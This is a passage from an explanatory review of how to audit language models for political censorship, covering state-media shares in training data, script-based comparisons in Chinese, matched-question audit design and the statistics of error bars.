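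Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, used a similar design to test 24 models on requests to gain power or take it from others. They changed the nationalities in each request and left the rest the same. They also included requests that models tend to refuse for reasons unrelated to power, and swapped pairs of neutral countries to see how much refusals varied by chance. They measured bias as:

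Direction of disagreement = (b − c) ÷ (b + c)

In a regional audit, b would be the number of matched pairs in which the model refuses only the Xinjiang version, and c the number in which it refuses only the Mindanao version. If b is 30 and c is 10, the result is 0.5. A split at least that uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance about twice in 1,000 audits.

Average refusal rates can hide such bias. In PowerBench, the averages for the American and Chinese sides differed by at most 1.7 points, yet individual models favoured one side more often than chance would explain. The query language also had large effects on individual models, but these mostly cancelled out in the average. An auditor should therefore analyse each model separately and run the matched requests in every language of interest.

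Refusal counts can also mislead, as they did in the tests of Qwen 2. The Kyiv Independent published a test of Alice, an assistant from the Russian company Yandex, on seven facts about the war in Ukraine. Alice refused 86 per cent of the questions in English and endorsed Russian propaganda in 86 per cent of its answers in Russian.

### Why refusals do not reveal intent

A refusal does not show why the developer trained the model to give it. A Chinese company may treat the legal ban on "inciting separatism" as part of its safety training. An American company may train its model to refuse requests for separatist propaganda because it fears violence. Both models might then refuse the same question about Xinjiang.

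*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* distinguishes between error messages, stock replies repeated word for word, and refusals that the model composes itself. Error messages and stock replies suggest a filter or rule outside the model, while composed refusals usually suggest training. None of these forms shows whether the aim was safety or censorship, and some composed refusals are just statements that the model does not recognise a person.

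Refusals that match a government's wishes do not prove deliberate suppression. In *The silence of the LLMs*, Urman and Makhortykh (2025) found that Bard consistently refused questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian, even when Google Search offered the information. Its refusals generally matched censorship guidelines that, according to leaked Yandex data, came from the Russian authorities. But Google might have blocked the same subjects to avoid errors about the war, rather than to follow those guidelines. The later Gemini chatbot restricted more political information than Google had publicly confirmed.

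Internal documents could help settle such cases. If a company added "Tibet" to a list of blocked terms just after a regulator's demand, that would be strong evidence of suppression. A safety dataset that mentioned Tibet only in examples about suicide would point to spillover. Instructions to the people who write and grade training examples would show what the company meant the model to refuse. Internal test results would show whether the company knew about wrongful refusals and chose not to fix them.

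Public documents rarely give this much detail. EU DisinfoLab compared the misinformation policies of 11 chatbots and found that the available information varied in clarity and accessibility. The Oversight Board wants companies to disclose how they respond to government requests that affect their models, and to tell users when a law, company policy or government pressure has shaped an answer. But informal pressure may leave no written record, so an auditor would still need to check whether the model's refusals changed when they should have according to the documents.

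## What if the texts are missing because someone suppressed them?

A model can answer badly because of both missing data and censorship. If a government closes the websites that reported on a protest, AI developers never collect their pages, and models have little to learn from. The models lack the information because the government censored it, not because the developers did.

Suppressing sources also changes the makeup of the text that remains. When official outlets write much of the surviving text in a language, a model trained on it tends to repeat their view, even if its developer has no political aim. The evidence for this second effect is much better, because researchers can count the pages that exist but not those that nobody collected.

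### Closed before anyone could collect them

After deadly riots in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, in July 2009, the authorities cut the region off from most of the internet for about ten months and shut down several popular Uyghur-language websites, including Diyarim and Salkin. Courts later jailed people who had run them. In August 2020, during protests in Inner Mongolia against cuts to teaching in Mongolian, the authorities took down Bainu, a Mongolian-language social network.

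Some training collections start too late to include pages that were removed years ago. FineWeb-2, an open collection of web text in languages other than English, draws on copies of the web from 2013 onwards. It cannot supply a model with a news page that disappeared in 2009, even if the model's developer wanted to include it. Other texts are missing because people who feared punishment never wrote them.

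An auditor cannot tell from the number of surviving pages how many were lost. A language with 166,000 pages may have lost a million more, or none. To show that someone suppressed the sources, the auditor needs records from outside the training data, such as web archives, court judgments or a press freedom group's list of closed sites.

### How much of the surviving text is official

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) give the broadest count of official text in training data. They searched FineWeb, which is in English, and FineWeb-2 for every page from the websites of a list of state media outlets. Their dataset, WORLDSTATEMEDIA, holds 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. Many articles appear in several copies of the web, and counting each web address once leaves 58 million.

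State media in this sense includes public broadcasters such as the BBC. The researchers therefore used ratings from a database called State Media Monitor to separate outlets under editorial control from independent ones. Six languages show how much the results vary:

| Language | Pages in FineWeb-2 | From state media (%) | Share of those from controlled outlets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8 | 58.5 |
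| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3 | 62.8 |
| Māori | 167,000 | 6.8 | 0 |
| Scottish Gaelic | 222,000 | 6.4 | 0 |
| Tibetan | 161,000 | 4.4 | 97.9 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 636 million | 0.2 | 74.8 |

Uyghur has the highest share of state media of any language in the dataset. But Māori and Scottish Gaelic also have high shares, and all their state media pages come from independent public broadcasters. A small language may have few other publishers who can afford to produce daily news, so a high share alone is not a sign of censorship.

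The Uyghur figure also doesn't show how much of the text follows Beijing's line. About 29,500 Uyghur pages come from state media, and about 17,300 of those come from outlets rated "controlled," roughly a tenth of all the Uyghur text. The other state media pages have no rating. "Controlled" does not always mean controlled by China, because in 2025 the database moved the US government's foreign broadcasters into that group, including Radio Free Asia, which is known for its reporting on Xinjiang. Li and colleagues do not break the Uyghur figure down by outlet, so readers can't separate these broadcasters from Chinese state media. The Tibetan figure has the same problem, since American broadcasters have published in Tibetan too.

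### Official wording on ordinary websites

Counting pages on official websites misses official text that other sites have copied. Waight, Yang and colleagues looked for the official wording instead. Their paper, *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), reports six studies, the first five of which concern China.

The first study compared 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training collection, with 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. The comparison used shared sequences of five words. About 3.1 million of the CulturaX documents, or 1.64 per cent, overlapped substantially with the official articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned China's leaders or political institutions, the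 share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent.

Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Brandon Stewart, explaining that the same phrases pass through newspapers, apps and reposts until they look like ordinary web text. A developer could therefore block every official site and still train on official wording. The 1.64 per cent is about eight times the share of Chinese pages that WORLDSTATEMEDIA attributes to state media. The two studies used different collections and definitions, but the contrast suggests that the 17.8 per cent for Uyghur could understate the share of official text.

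Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so the second study tested whether their models had memorised official phrases. The researchers gave OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the official articles. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of them nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages.

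### Adding official news to a model's training

The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. Waight and colleagues chose Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its training on up to 64,000 documents from one of three sets:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, similar in topic, date and length
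- ordinary Chinese web pages of similar length, without the official text

They then gave every version the same fine-tuning in English and asked it 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a version that had received only the fine-tuning, and chose the answer more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra documents had no effect, GPT-4o would choose the new version's answer about half the time.

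After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new version gave the more favourable answer almost 80 per cent of the time when asked in Chinese. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

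Nobody had trained these versions to refuse or praise the government. The documents alone changed the answers, so a favourable account of a region does not show that a developer intended it. Asking in another language only partly avoids the effect. Answers in Traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the Simplified Chinese of the articles, also became more favourable, and there was some effect in English.

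The size of the effect in commercial models is less certain. Models tend to retain what they are trained on last, and Llama was trained on the official articles at the end, whereas a commercial model's training data would mix them with trillions of other words. The experiment also added official text without removing critical text, and censorship does both. Oji and colleagues did remove text in their Persian experiment, but the facts involved were not politically sensitive.

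The fourth study tested commercial models for the same effect. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for questions that did not concern China. When language models did the judging, the figure ranged from 69 per cent for Claude Sonnet to 88 per cent for the larger Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same tendency with questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

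### Why the 37-country audit ties language to country

In their sixth study, Waight and colleagues tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. They put about 134 questions on each of 37 countries to four models, in English and in the country's main language. A language model then judged which answer was more favourable to the country. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the answer in its own language was judged more favourable. For the countries with the freest press, the answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or the English ones slightly more so. The researchers replicated the result on newer models in 2026.

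The study included a country only if at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its official language live there. The answer to a Spanish question about Mexico would draw on text from Spain, Argentina and many other countries, which would hide any effect of Mexico's own media. Text in Vietnamese comes mostly from Vietnam, so the effect of the government's control of the press should be easier to see.

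The audit can't separate the effect of language from that of country because each country contributes only one language. There is no Vietnamese text from a Vietnam with a free press to compare against. If Vietnamese speakers write more warmly about their country for other reasons, such as patriotism or politeness towards officials, the answers could look the same. The audit therefore shows a correlation, and the evidence that media control causes it comes largely from the Chinese experiments.

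The researchers ruled out some alternatives. They asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages and did not find the same pattern, so asking in the language of a less free country does not simply produce praise for every government. Using Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language also made no important difference.

Comparing models by their developers' countries can also confuse the effect of country with the effect of language. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* gives the example of YandexGPT, which supports only Russian and English, so Russian texts may influence it more than they influence a model that supports many languages.

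The audit also leaves out minority languages such as Uyghur, because it covers only national official ones. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes many consistently worded texts in a language that is rare in training data and concentrated in one country. Uyghur, most of whose speakers live in China, may fit that description, but the study did not test it.

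### One language in two scripts

Chinese can help researchers partly separate the effects of language and country, because people in mainland China write in Simplified characters, while people in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use Traditional ones. The same short question can be written in either script without changing its grammar or wording. In *The Impact of Online Censorship on LLMs* (2024), Ahmed and Knockel proposed using the two scripts to study censorship. They also found that Common Crawl, the web archive behind many training collections, contained pages from 325 of 326 websites known to follow Chinese censorship rules.

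For the full study, *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025), Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt asked seven Western models to "tell me about" 1,147 sensitive subjects, including censored keywords and the names of political prisoners, and 491 random nouns for comparison. They asked each question ten times in each script.

In one example, ChatGPT answered a question about the Uyghurs in both Simplified and Traditional Chinese characters. The Simplified answer described farming, music and festivals, and mentioned some tension with Han people, while the Traditional answer described surveillance, camps and genocide.

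To compare thousands of replies, the researchers trained a program to distinguish articles in Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia that follows Chinese censorship rules, from those in Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks. The program correctly classified 91 per cent of a separate set of news articles. Before classifying the replies, the researchers converted those in Traditional characters to Simplified so that the program could not classify them by script.

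On the sensitive subjects, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 gave replies resembling censored text significantly more often in Simplified characters than in Traditional ones. But Llama also showed a significant difference on the random nouns, where censorship is an unlikely cause, so only the other three showed a difference specific to sensitive subjects. The program classified almost none of the two Claude models' Simplified replies as censored, but a substantial share of their Traditional ones.

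The refusals do not fit a simple account of censorship either. The seven models produced 9,835 refusals in Traditional characters and 7,850 in Simplified, and Gemini 1.5 Flash accounted for most of the difference. Ahmed and colleagues treat a significant difference in either direction as possible evidence of censorship in the training data. But when a model refuses more often in the less censored script, uneven safety training seems a better explanation.

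This is close to a natural experiment, because the model, the developer and almost all of the language stay the same, while the body of text that the model associates with each script changes. The two bodies of text differ in size and culture as well as in censorship, and the researchers accept that they cannot prove the cause without seeing the training data. Traditional Chinese is not a neutral standard either, since writers in Taiwan have their own views of Beijing.

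Mongolian might allow a similar test. People in Inner Mongolia traditionally use a vertical script, while independent Mongolia mainly uses Cyrillic. An auditor would first need a model that can read both scripts well enough.

### When a chatbot searches official sources

Censored sources can also affect an answer when a chatbot searches the web. Searching in English does not avoid the problem, because governments also write for foreign readers. Li and colleagues compared controlled outlets in Russia and Ukraine and found 215,984 articles in English from Russia and 4,066 from Ukraine. In the English articles, Russian outlets supplied 79 per cent of the facts about the Mejlis, a representative body of the Crimean Tatars, and linked it to extremism. Ukrainian outlets described its members as legitimate representatives living under occupation. In the Russian-language and Ukrainian-language articles,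 Ukrainian outlets supplied 68 per cent of the facts about the Mejlis.

The researchers then gave state media articles to four 2024 models, along with the BORDERLINES questions about disputed territories. They varied whether the articles were in English, for foreign readers, or in a country's own language. They also varied whether the articles came from the country associated with the question's language or from all the countries that claim the territory.

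Articles from one country's outlets shifted the answers towards that country's claims, and articles in English had the strongest effect. The researchers compared how often answers agreed with Wikipedia when the question was in the controlling country's language and when it was in a rival's. With English articles from a single country, one rate was more than double the other for Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R. The English articles may be more partisan, or claims in English may influence models more, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

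Combining articles from all the claimants made every model's answers more consistent across languages, but led to the lowest agreement with Wikipedia. State media articles reduced that agreement in 8 of 16 tests, while Wikipedia articles increased it in 7 of 8. The comparison favours Wikipedia because Wikipedia was also the standard for a correct answer.

Commercial AI systems also cite state media more when people ask questions in a national language than when they ask in English. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) examined 2,961 citations of domestic news outlets in 16 countries. State-controlled outlets received 16.7 per cent of the citations when the question was in the national language and 6.0 per cent when it was in English. In the national language, state outlets' share of citations was about equal to their share of web traffic, while commercial outlets with similar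 traffic had a citation share 0.61 times their traffic share. State media may gain partly because AI systems miss commercial news, since some commercial outlets use paywalls or block crawlers, the programs that copy web pages.

### Text that goes missing without a censor

Publishers who block crawlers also change what models learn. Among FineWeb's English state media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to about 70 per cent in late 2023 and 93 per cent in mid-2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest rise to publishers opting out, because the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while the number from controlled outlets changed much less. Part of the 93 per cent is due to the new rating of the American broadcasters. With the 2022 ratings, the share rises from 33 to 82 per cent.

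State media makes up less than 1 per cent of English pages, so these changes may matter little in English. The effect could be larger in a small language such as Māori. If all the broadcasters that publish in Māori blocked crawlers, future collections could lose about 7 per cent of their Māori text without any government censoring it.

Filters can remove far more text. To choose languages for their audit, Waight and colleagues started with the 160 that a standard detector had identified in Common Crawl. FineWeb-2 distinguishes 1,868 combinations of language and script. A developer who relied on the narrower detector could mislabel or discard pages in hundreds of languages. Minimum size requirements also exclude languages. WORLDSTATEMEDIA leaves out those with fewer than 100,000 pages, and Tibetan is included with only 161,000.

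Quality rules can exclude a language by accident. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde prepared text for a model that covers 34 European languages. Tilde removed documents with fewer than 50 words and those whose words were unusually long on average. Tibetan separates syllables with small marks and does not put spaces between words, so a program that looks for spaces would treat a whole Tibetan phrase as one long word. Tilde's model does not cover Tibetan, but a developer who applied such rules to every language could remove almost every Tibetan page.

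Developers also remove text on purpose. Bergmanis and colleagues wanted to keep Russian propaganda out of their model, so they excluded websites on official and other blacklists. They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining text. They then used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 topics and removed those with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects. This removed about 5 per cent of the Russian documents.

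A developer that filters out a whole topic also removes independent journalism and scholarship about it. Much of the writing on Chechnya, for example, is in Russian and concerns war or history. If a model trained on the filtered text gave a poor account of the Chechen wars, an auditor might suspect that someone wanted to hide them. The developer did cause part of the shortage, but it was trying to keep out falsehoods, so the result is data scarcity rather than deliberate suppression.

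Some communities choose to withhold their own records. Under the principle of Indigenous data sovereignty, Indigenous peoples should govern the collection and use of data about their communities, lands and languages. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, collected more than 300 hours of recorded Māori speech from volunteers in 2018. It used the recordings to build its own speech recognition and declined to give them to large technology companies. A community can make the same choice about written genealogies or accounts of sacred places. It may want language models to lack this information, in which case collecting more text to improve their answers would override its decision.

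### Three questions to answer separately

An audit should establish whether text is missing, who caused the gap, and whether the developer added any restrictions of its own. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

For the first, an auditor can count documents on the subject in open collections such as FineWeb-2. The count is only a guide to the training data of commercial models, whose developers may have bought or copied other texts. Testing for memorised phrases can show that a model was trained on a particular source, but a failed test proves little, because models memorise only a small part of their training data.

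A page may be missing from a model's training data because a court closed the site, the publisher blocked crawlers, or a filter misidentified its language. It helps to check when the pages disappeared and which collections lack them. If a newspaper's pages disappear from every collection in the month when police raided its office, censorship is a likely cause. If they disappear only from collections whose crawlers the newspaper has blocked, the publisher's own decision is more likely.

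The third question is about censorship, which Pan and Xu define as restrictions that a government requires and companies carry out. A model that repeats the official account because little else survived is not censored in this sense, although its sources were. Comparing models can show whether one favours the official account more than its sources would explain. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 gave a more favourable answer about China than GPT-4o on 99 per cent of their questions. GPT-4o's answers already become more favourable when the question is in Chinese, so the influence of official text on GPT-4o cannot explain why DeepSeek-R1's are more favourable still. DeepSeek may have trained its model to answer this way, or trained it on a larger share of official text.

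All three answers can point to suppression at once. A government may close a region's newspapers and also require developers to restrict the subject. If only the restriction were lifted, the model could still provide little information about the subject.

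## How can an audit combine these controls?

An auditor can ask a suspected model and a reference model matched sensitive and harmless questions about one region, in two languages, with and without translated sources. If the sources contain the answers and only the suspected model still does much worse on the sensitive questions than on the harmless ones, scarce training data can't explain the difference. The audit would still not show whether the developer meant to suppress the subject or whether safety training had this effect unintentionally.

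No published study seems to combine all these controls. Zhang and colleagues came close by crossing question type with query language, but they did not supply documents or separate sensitive subjects from harmless ones.

### Setting up the questions

Suppose the subject is recent politics in Tibet, the source language is Tibetan and the second query language is English. The auditor could proceed as follows:

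1. List sensitive events from outside records, such as censored posts or human rights reports, before asking any model about them.
2. Write one factual question about each event, with an answer that reliable sources confirm.
3. Find a harmless question about Tibet to match each sensitive one.
4. Translate all the questions and have native speakers check them.
5. Ask both models every question in both languages, once closed-book and once with an article that contains the answer, in the language of the question.

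The order matters because an auditor who starts from questions the suspected model has already failed will include some that it failed by chance. The reference model will then look better on those questions even if nobody has suppressed anything.

With 200 sensitive and 200 harmless questions, this design has 3,200 combinations of question, language, document condition and model. Ten attempts at each would produce 32,000 replies. Adding an unrelated document as a placebo, and testing the original article as well as its translation, would double the total to 64,000.

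### Choosing harmless matches

A good match resembles the sensitive question in everything that affects difficulty except its politics. The main features are the source language, the number of documents that give the answer, and the type of question. This invented example compares two possible matches for a question about a protest:

| | Sensitive question | Poor match | Better match |
|---|---|---|---|
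| **Question** | When did students protest in a county town? | What do villagers call a certain lute? | When did a bridge open in the same county? |
| **Main source language** | Tibetan | Tibetan | Tibetan |
| **Documents that give the answer** | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| **Form of the answer** | A date | A local word | A date |

Questions about a region's music are often a poor match for questions about its politics because the two kinds of fact reach different readers. Romanou and colleagues class traditional instruments and folk practices as region-embedded, and major historical events as region-anchored. Frontier models scored 14.5 points lower on region-embedded questions. If an auditor compares famous uprisings with village music, suppression may therefore lower a model's score on the uprisings by a similar amount and leave no gap between the two scores.

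Geography can cause the opposite mistake. Atlases and encyclopedias in many languages give the height of a mountain or the course of a river, but few record who won a county election. An unrestricted model could therefore do much better on rivers than on elections, and the auditor might take the difference for censorship.

Public events make better matches, since they also have dates, places and participants. Examples include the opening of a railway station, a sports competition or the routine appointment of an official. However, some events seem harmless but are sensitive, such as a flood that officials handled badly. An auditor can use earlier audits to find safer subjects. The DeepSeek audit in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* detected no censorship on the environment or rural issues, so local farming schemes may be suitable.

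#### Counting the documents

Recall tends to rise with the logarithm of the number of documents, so a difference between 10 and 20 matters about as much as one between 1,000 and 2,000. An auditor might reasonably accept a match with between half and twice as many documents as the subject. The auditor should count only documents that contain the answer, and treat ten copies of one news report as one source. The auditor should also record how many documents give a different answer, because official reports may contradict independent accounts of a protest.

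Matching in this way leaves out most of the effect of suppressing sources. Suppose 500 pages once covered a protest, and website closures left 12. The auditor matches the protest with a harmless event that has about 12 pages, so the comparison measures only what the model loses for reasons other than the missing text. That is the right comparison for judging the developer, but it understates how much censorship as a whole has kept from people who want to know about the protest.

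Some sensitive questions have no suitable match because people dispute the answer. Romanou and colleagues class disputed events and political positions as region-conditional, because the accepted answer varies by region. Asking when a protest took place is less prone to this problem than asking who was to blame for the violence.

The auditor can check the matching on several reference models before testing the suspected one. If they all score 20 points lower on the sensitive set, the questions are probably badly matched and need revision.

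### Keeping the translations equally difficult

Researchers in educational testing have known for decades that translation can change how hard a question is. The same is true for language models. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 small open models translated versions of a mathematics test and a general-knowledge test, and compared each version with the English one.

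Models perform worse overall in some languages, so the researchers needed to separate that handicap from changes in the difficulty of particular questions. They estimated the handicap using "anchors", the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. They then looked for other questions that were harder or easier than expected from that estimate.

On average, 48 per cent of the mathematics questions and 32 per cent of the general-knowledge questions had changed significantly in difficulty. In Swahili, the figure for general knowledge was 69 per cent. Across both tests, the average change was equivalent to about 22 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. Difficulty was less stable in subjects such as the humanities and social sciences than in scientific ones, so it may also be unstable for questions about regional politics. The results also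 cast doubt on Zhang and colleagues' assumption that a question is equally difficult in every language.

An auditor can use harmless questions as anchors and remove or retranslate any question whose difficulty shifts too far between languages. This screening should use only reference models. If the suspected model refuses a question in Tibetan and answers it in English, the question will look badly translated, and removing it would destroy evidence of censorship. The screening also needs many reference models, because two are too few to reliably estimate a single question's difficulty.

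OECD's *PISA 2025 Technical Standards* (2025) provides a translation procedure for a test that compares 15-year-olds across countries. Two translators work independently on new questions, and their versions are then reconciled into one. The translators must also document any deliberate change, such as replacing an unfamiliar object, so that outside checkers can review it. These rules apply only to languages that more than 10 per cent of a country's target pupils use in the test. An audit in Tibetan would need the full procedure even though Tibetan speakers are a small minority in China.

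Translation errors distort the comparison less when the auditor tests two models in the same language. A badly worded Tibetan question is likely to worsen both models' answers, so much of its effect cancels out. The effect doesn't cancel out this way when the auditor compares answers in Tibetan with answers in English.

### A worked example

These invented scores are percentages of correct answers to questions in English:

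| | Harmless questions | Sensitive questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected model, closed-book | 60 | 35 | 25 |
| Reference model, closed-book | 62 | 55 | 7 |
| Suspected model, with translated sources | 92 | 68 | 24 |
| Reference model, with translated sources | 93 | 91 | 2 |

The reference model's 7-point drop suggests that the sensitive questions are slightly harder to answer from memory. Subtracting those 7 points from the suspected model's 25-point drop leaves an extra drop of 18 points. With sources, the extra drop is 24 − 2 = 22 points.

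Pure scarcity would have produced different results. If both models had equally little text on the sensitive subjects, their drops would be about the same. If only the suspected model lacked the text, it could have the same closed-book scores as in the example, but the articles should then close the gap:

| | Suspected model, closed-book | Suspected model, with sources | Extra drop, closed-book | Extra drop, with sources |
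|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models lack the text equally | 60 and 53 | 92 and 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the suspected model lacks the text | 60 and 35 | 92 and 90 | 18 | 0 |
| Scores in the example | 60 and 35 | 92 and 68 | 18 | 22 |

Each pair lists the harmless score first, then the sensitive score. The reference model's scores are the same in every row. The closed-book gap therefore doesn't distinguish suppression from a difference in training data, but the gap that remains when the model is given sources does.

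In the example, the number of points the articles added can mislead because the suspected model had more room to improve on sensitive questions. It gained 32 points on harmless questions and 33 on sensitive ones, but the articles corrected 80 per cent of its failures on harmless questions and only 51 per cent on sensitive ones. For the reference model, the figures were 82 and 80 per cent.

Even with the article, the suspected model failed 64 of 200 sensitive questions and 16 of 200 harmless ones. The next step is to read these failures and keep separate counts of refusals, omissions and statements that contradict the article. Asking the same kinds of questions about a second region with similar risks can then help distinguish suppression from safety-training spillover.

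### How many questions does the audit need?

An extra drop of 18 points could be chance if the audit is small. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the calculation for tests of language models. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, with one reply to each, the standard error of its score is:

SE = √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

The extra drop combines four scores. Treating them as independent, the auditor adds the four squared standard errors and takes the square root:

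SE = √[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.62 × 0.38 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ n] = √(0.951 ÷ n)

With 200 questions in each cell (each combination of model and question type), the standard error is 6.9 points. The 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times that, or about 13.5 points, so the interval around the 18-point result runs from 4.5 to 31.5 and excludes zero. With 100 questions per cell, the margin is about 19 points and the interval runs from about −1 to 37, so the same result could be chance.

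The comparison with sources is more precise because scores close to 100 per cent vary less. Its margin of error is 9 points with 200 questions and 13 with 100, so the interval around the 22-point gap excludes zero in both cases.

#### Pairing and shared documents

Treating the scores as independent ignores the fact that both models answer the same questions. Miller recommends subtracting one model's result from the other's on each question before calculating the standard error. If the models tend to find the same questions hard, this removes much of the noise:

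SE(paired) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r · SE₁ · SE₂)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' results. With 200 questions, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the margin from 13.5 to 9.6 points. The correlation may be lower on the sensitive questions, because suppression can make the suspected model fail questions that the reference model answers correctly.

Questions that share a source document have the opposite effect. If a model misunderstands or refuses an article, it may fail every question about it, so four questions on one article provide less evidence than four questions on different articles. With m questions per article and a correlation c between their results, the margin grows by a factor of about √[1 + (m − 1)c]. The last column below assumes four questions per article and a correlation of 0.3:

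| Questions per cell | Margin, independent scores | Margin, paired models | Margin, independent scores with shared articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.1 | 13.5 | 26.3 |
| 200 | 13.5 | 9.6 | 18.6 |
| 400 | 9.6 | 6.8 | 13.2 |

If questions share articles, 200 per cell would no longer be enough to distinguish the 18-point gap from zero. The correction for shared text can be even larger. Miller found that it tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage.

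Collecting ten replies to each of 200 questions reduces the noise in each question's score, but it is not equivalent to asking 2,000 questions. In one of Miller's examples, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, ten replies reduce the variance by 60 per cent, and no number of replies can reduce it by more than two-thirds. A 60 per cent reduction would narrow the 13.5-point margin to about 8.5 points. Miller also advises against lowering a model's randomness setting to reduce the noise, because this changes the behaviour being tested.

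#### Planning for smaller gaps

Auditors can estimate the required number of questions in advance. For a four-in-five chance of detecting a true extra drop of size d at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the formula is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.951 ÷ d²

Detecting an 18-point drop requires about 230 questions per cell, and detecting a 10-point drop requires about 750. These figures are for independent scores, so a paired design would need fewer questions.

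An auditor needs even more questions to claim that there is no suppression. The auditor has to decide beforehand how large an extra drop would matter, such as 5 points, and show that the whole interval lies within that limit. Even if the measured gap were zero, this would take roughly 1,500 questions per cell, or about half as many if the correlation between the models were 0.5.

Comparisons between query languages are also less precise. Suppose the closed-book scores in Tibetan are 40 and 28 for the suspected model and 44 and 37 for the reference model. The extra drop is 5 points, with a margin of 13 points for 200 questions per cell. This differs from the extra drop in English by 13 points, but the margin for that difference is about 19 points, so the audit doesn't show that the two drops differ or that the restriction applies only in English.

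Running many comparisons increases the risk of a false alarm. Testing five models in two languages, with and without sources, gives 20 comparisons, and on average one would pass the 5 per cent threshold by chance even if there were no suppression. *evalci* (2026) describes software that corrects for this across every comparison, including those an analyst might prefer not to report. The simplest approach is to name one main comparison before starting, such as the extra drop in English with sources.

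### Testing the audit itself

Asking more questions does not reduce the variation that comes from question wording, model settings and grading. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) warns that ordinary confidence intervals ignore this variation and are therefore too narrow. The paper cites a re-evaluation of studies that used language models to label data, in which changes of model or prompt led to wrong conclusions on 31 per cent of the hypotheses. Someone who chose the settings deliberately could have reversed the direction of 68 per cent of the significant effects. An auditor should therefore fix the questions, settings and grading rules in advance, and try several wordings of each question.

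Two trial runs can reveal faults in the design. In the first, the auditor compares the reference model with itself, using two separate sets of replies, and should find an extra drop near zero. In the second, the auditor secretly instructs a copy of the reference model to avoid one harmless subject, such as bridges, and checks whether the audit detects the avoidance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method that includes both kinds of check, but to measure changes in a model's output rather than censorship.

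Technical faults can also look like evidence of suppression. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) repeated requests through a service that initially returned a stored copy of an earlier response for 99.8 per cent of the repeats. In a censorship audit, the same fault could make a wrong date that the model gave once look like a falsehood it always repeats. Anand also received empty replies from reasoning models that had reached their length limit. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* counted DeepSeek's empty replies to eight prompts as censorship. Auditors should therefore log response identifiers and length limits, and count empty replies separately from refusals.

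### Linking patterns to causes

The full set of results can narrow down the possible causes, but each pattern leaves at least one other explanation open:

| Pattern | Cause it favours | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Both models drop on sensitive questions, and sources close the gap | Scarce data | Restrictions in both models that supplied text overrides |
| Only the suspected model drops, and sources close the gap | Less training text on the sensitive subjects in that model | Suppression that supplied text overrides |
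| Only the suspected model drops, and the gap remains with sources | Suppression | Safety-training spillover, or unfair grading |
| Both models drop, and the gap remains with sources | Spillover common to both models | Harder articles, or suppression in both models |
| The suspected model does badly on both sets in both languages | Weak knowledge of the whole region | A restriction on any mention of the region |
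| Both models do badly on both sets in Tibetan but not in English | Weak command of Tibetan | Suppression in Tibetan that low scores conceal |
| The suspected model has a clear extra drop in only one language | A filter or restriction that depends on wording | Mistranslated questions that affect the models differently |
| There is no extra drop, and the interval is narrow | No large suppression of the facts tested | Slanted answers that still contain the facts, or "harmless" questions that are also restricted |

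The worked example shows the third pattern, which is strong evidence that scarce data is not the whole explanation. Scarce data could still account for part of the closed-book drop, since a developer can restrict a subject that is also scarce in its model's training data.

### When the reference model is a poor guide

The reference model may have the same bias as the suspected one, in which case the audit would underestimate the problem. Suppose the reference model would have scored 61 instead of 55 on the sensitive questions without its own safety training. Its drop would then have been 1 point rather than 7, and the suspected model's extra drop would have been 24 points rather than 18.

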